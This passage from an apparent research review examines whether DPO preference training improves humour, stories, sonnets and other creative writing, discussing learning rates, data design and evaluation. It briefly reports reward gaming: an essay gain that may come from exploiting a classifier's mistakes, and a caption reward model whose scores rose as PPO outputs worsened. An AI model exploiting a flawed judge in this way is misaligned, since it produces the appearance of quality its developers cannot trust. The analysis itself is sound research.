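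In the standard datasets, the two answers in each pair usually took similar positions. The team therefore wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were chosen, DPO raised the share of supportive answers about immigration by 0.53 in a small Llama model. When the opposing answers were chosen, the model moved only partway towards them.

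Standard preference data can affect fiction even if they leave the opinions a model expresses unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired answers differed mostly in length, tone and writing style, which are central to a story. Training on them could therefore change a model's prose considerably, as DPO did with the Olmo model's story endings.

The chosen and rejected jokes in HumorGen's pairs differed consistently. Neurotic jokes made up 27.5% of the chosen jokes and 5.5% of the rejected ones, while puns and other wordplay made up 5.0% of the chosen jokes and 31.1% of the rejected ones. If the personas were paired at random, guessing the chosen joke from the personas alone would be right about 76% of the time. The DPO model could therefore have learned a pattern from the pairs despite their noisy rankings, even if that pattern was mainly one judge's preference for anxious jokes.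 The high loss on held-out pairs suggests that the model didn't learn it reliably.

### Whether the run changed the model

A learning rate that is too low could explain this. According to the *lora primer*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that provides fine-tuning tools, LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate used to train all the weights, and people often keep the lower rate by mistake. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the best rate is roughly the same whatever the size of the added matrices, so HumorGen's choice of size wouldn't make up for a low rate.

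Evidence from DPO also supports this. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested LoRA learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and chose $10^{-4}$, 200 times HumorGen's $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

The Reddit and creativity experiments used LoRA with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and DPO helped in both. The pun team used an even lower rate than HumorGen but trained for many more steps. Undertraining is therefore a plausible cause of HumorGen's null result.

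It can't be the whole explanation, because the same settings improved HumorGen's reasoning model. The ordinary DPO model's training loss also fell to 0.512, while its held-out loss never went below 0.742. The model may have memorised the training pairs without learning much that applied to new ones. But if the reference model was untuned Qwen, part of the low training loss could come from SFT, which had already raised the probability of the chosen jokes.

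The sonnet run was very short. Feng and Yang trained on 97 pairs in batches of eight and got their best result after two epochs, or about 25 updates. More updates might not have helped, since the version with 325 pairs never improved on the SFT model.

The choice of learning rate can easily distort a comparison between methods. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama-2-7B's average accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning was 66.2% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 77.6% at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and 61.1% at $5 \times 10^{-4}$. *Learning Rate Matters* re-tested nine supposed improvements on LoRA because researchers had often demonstrated them with fixed or barely tuned settings. Ordinary LoRA may be good enough when properly tuned, as the paper's title suggests. Most experiments on creative text report only one learning rate for DPO, so they have the same weakness.

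Bhatia and colleagues found that larger values of $\beta$ produced larger changes in opinion, although in theory a smaller $\beta$ allows the model to move further from the reference. Since $\beta$ also multiplies each update, a small value can slow training, and their runs may have ended well before reaching the theoretical optimum.

### Qualities that a program can check

DPO can help even when no program can check the quality that matters, as it did on captions, stories and creativity tasks. Two other gains, on puns and a student's style, involved qualities that a program could measure.

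Having clear right and wrong answers does not guarantee a large gain from DPO. Besides the sonnets, Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions had the same meaning, using the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect one as the rejected answer. DPO raised accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05% when they trained all the weights, and from 87.70% to 88.48% when they used LoRA. Switching from LoRA to training all the weights raised accuracy more than adding DPO did.

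The pun team didn't use its detectors to label the preference pairs, so the gain can't have come from the detectors making the labels more reliable. The detectors mainly made the gain easier to measure than it would have been with a noisy judge of humour.

For essays, the classifier did label the pairs, but part of that gain may come from exploiting its mistakes.

### The case for a preference stage

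The *Index SLM Technical Report* argues that preference training such as DPO helps most with tasks like writing, where people can compare answers but can't list everything a good answer should contain. Its evidence comes from a model with 1.9 billion parameters. The team sampled several answers to each writing prompt, scored them with a reward model and used the scores to form preference pairs.

The table shows average scores out of 3 on the team's own test, which contained more than 300 prompts.

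| Category | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 | +0.124 |
| Open questions | 2.695 | 2.735 | +0.040 |
| Following instructions | 2.143 | 2.178 | +0.035 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 | +0.012 |
| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 | −0.095 |

Writing improved most, as the team would expect, but it was one of three areas that the DPO data targeted, so the result may reflect the choice of data rather than anything special about writing. The gain is also small for a test of this size. With about 60 prompts per category and scores that typically vary by 0.6 points, the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 0.11. The team describes knowledge as essentially unchanged, although the knowledge score fell by nearly as much as the writing score rose.

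In a separate test, mixing ordinary pre-training text into SFT raised the writing score from 1.893 to 2.243, a gain almost three times as large as DPO's. The team didn't test more SFT on the chosen answers, so the DPO experiment doesn't show how much of DPO's gain came from comparing chosen answers with rejected ones.

For an older project, *Weaver* (2024), professional writers and editors drew up principles of good writing, and a language model rewrote good texts to break one of those principles. Each preference pair consisted of the original and its worse version, so it could teach a specific lesson, such as avoiding a cliché, without the two texts differing in everything else. However, Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of very similar texts is the most likely to make the chosen answer less probable.

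Weaver's main evaluation compared the finished models with general ones such as GPT-4. Weaver also had its own pre-training and SFT data, so a win over GPT-4 can't show how much the preference stage contributed. A useful test would compare Weaver before and after that stage, with an equal amount of extra SFT as a control.

### Is judging a joke easier than writing one?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when comparisons should be most useful. It starts from the finding that training a language model with a reward model often works better than training it directly on the comparisons. This is surprising because the reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from those same comparisons.

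Their explanation is that judging can be simpler than writing. A few thousand comparisons might be enough to learn a good judge but not a good writer. In online training, the language model can then write new answers and learn from the judge's scores. If judging is as hard as writing, online training has no advantage. In their experiments on summaries, the advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long.

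The theory mainly supports using PPO and online DPO over offline DPO, which doesn't learn a separate reward model. It doesn't directly predict whether offline DPO will beat SFT. But if it applies to humour, good preference data could help much more than offline DPO results suggest.

For a person, judging a joke is obviously easier than writing one, since people who can't write jokes still laugh at them. An automatic judge has a harder task because it must predict other people's reactions. Still, it doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose the quality of a model's jokes follows a normal distribution, and the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality. The judge will then rank a random pair correctly with probability

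$$a=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

If the judge picks the best of 50 jokes, the average quality of its pick will be $2.25\rho$ standard deviations above the model's mean.

| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with quality | Share of the model's jokes worse than a typical pick |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.09 | 58% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 76% |
| 74% | 0.68 | 94% |
| 82% | 0.84 | 97% |

The reward model for the 2024 captions ranked 74% of pairs of human-written captions correctly. It was probably less accurate on captions generated by the language model, but using it to choose from 50 of them still raised the win rate. To that extent, judging captions seems easier than writing them.

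The training results fit the theory less well. PPO used the same reward model and should have had an advantage over offline DPO, but it did worse. The theory requires a judge that stays reliable as the model being trained changes, and this reward model gave higher and higher scores to captions that were getting worse. Lange's automatic reward had a similar problem, since it already rated the SFT model's captions above human ones that people preferred. Jokes may therefore be difficult less because judging them is inherently hard than because the available judges work only on familiar text.

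Poetic form would be a fairer test of the theory because a program can count syllables and check rhymes in any new poem. It also leaves room for improvement, since Feng and Yang note that their SFT model followed rhyme and metre only loosely. If the theory is right, online training with such a program should improve the form more than further SFT on Shakespeare. It might not fix problems with meaning, such as the line "Who liped in assent to kiss each other's burs" in the model's continuation of one sonnet.
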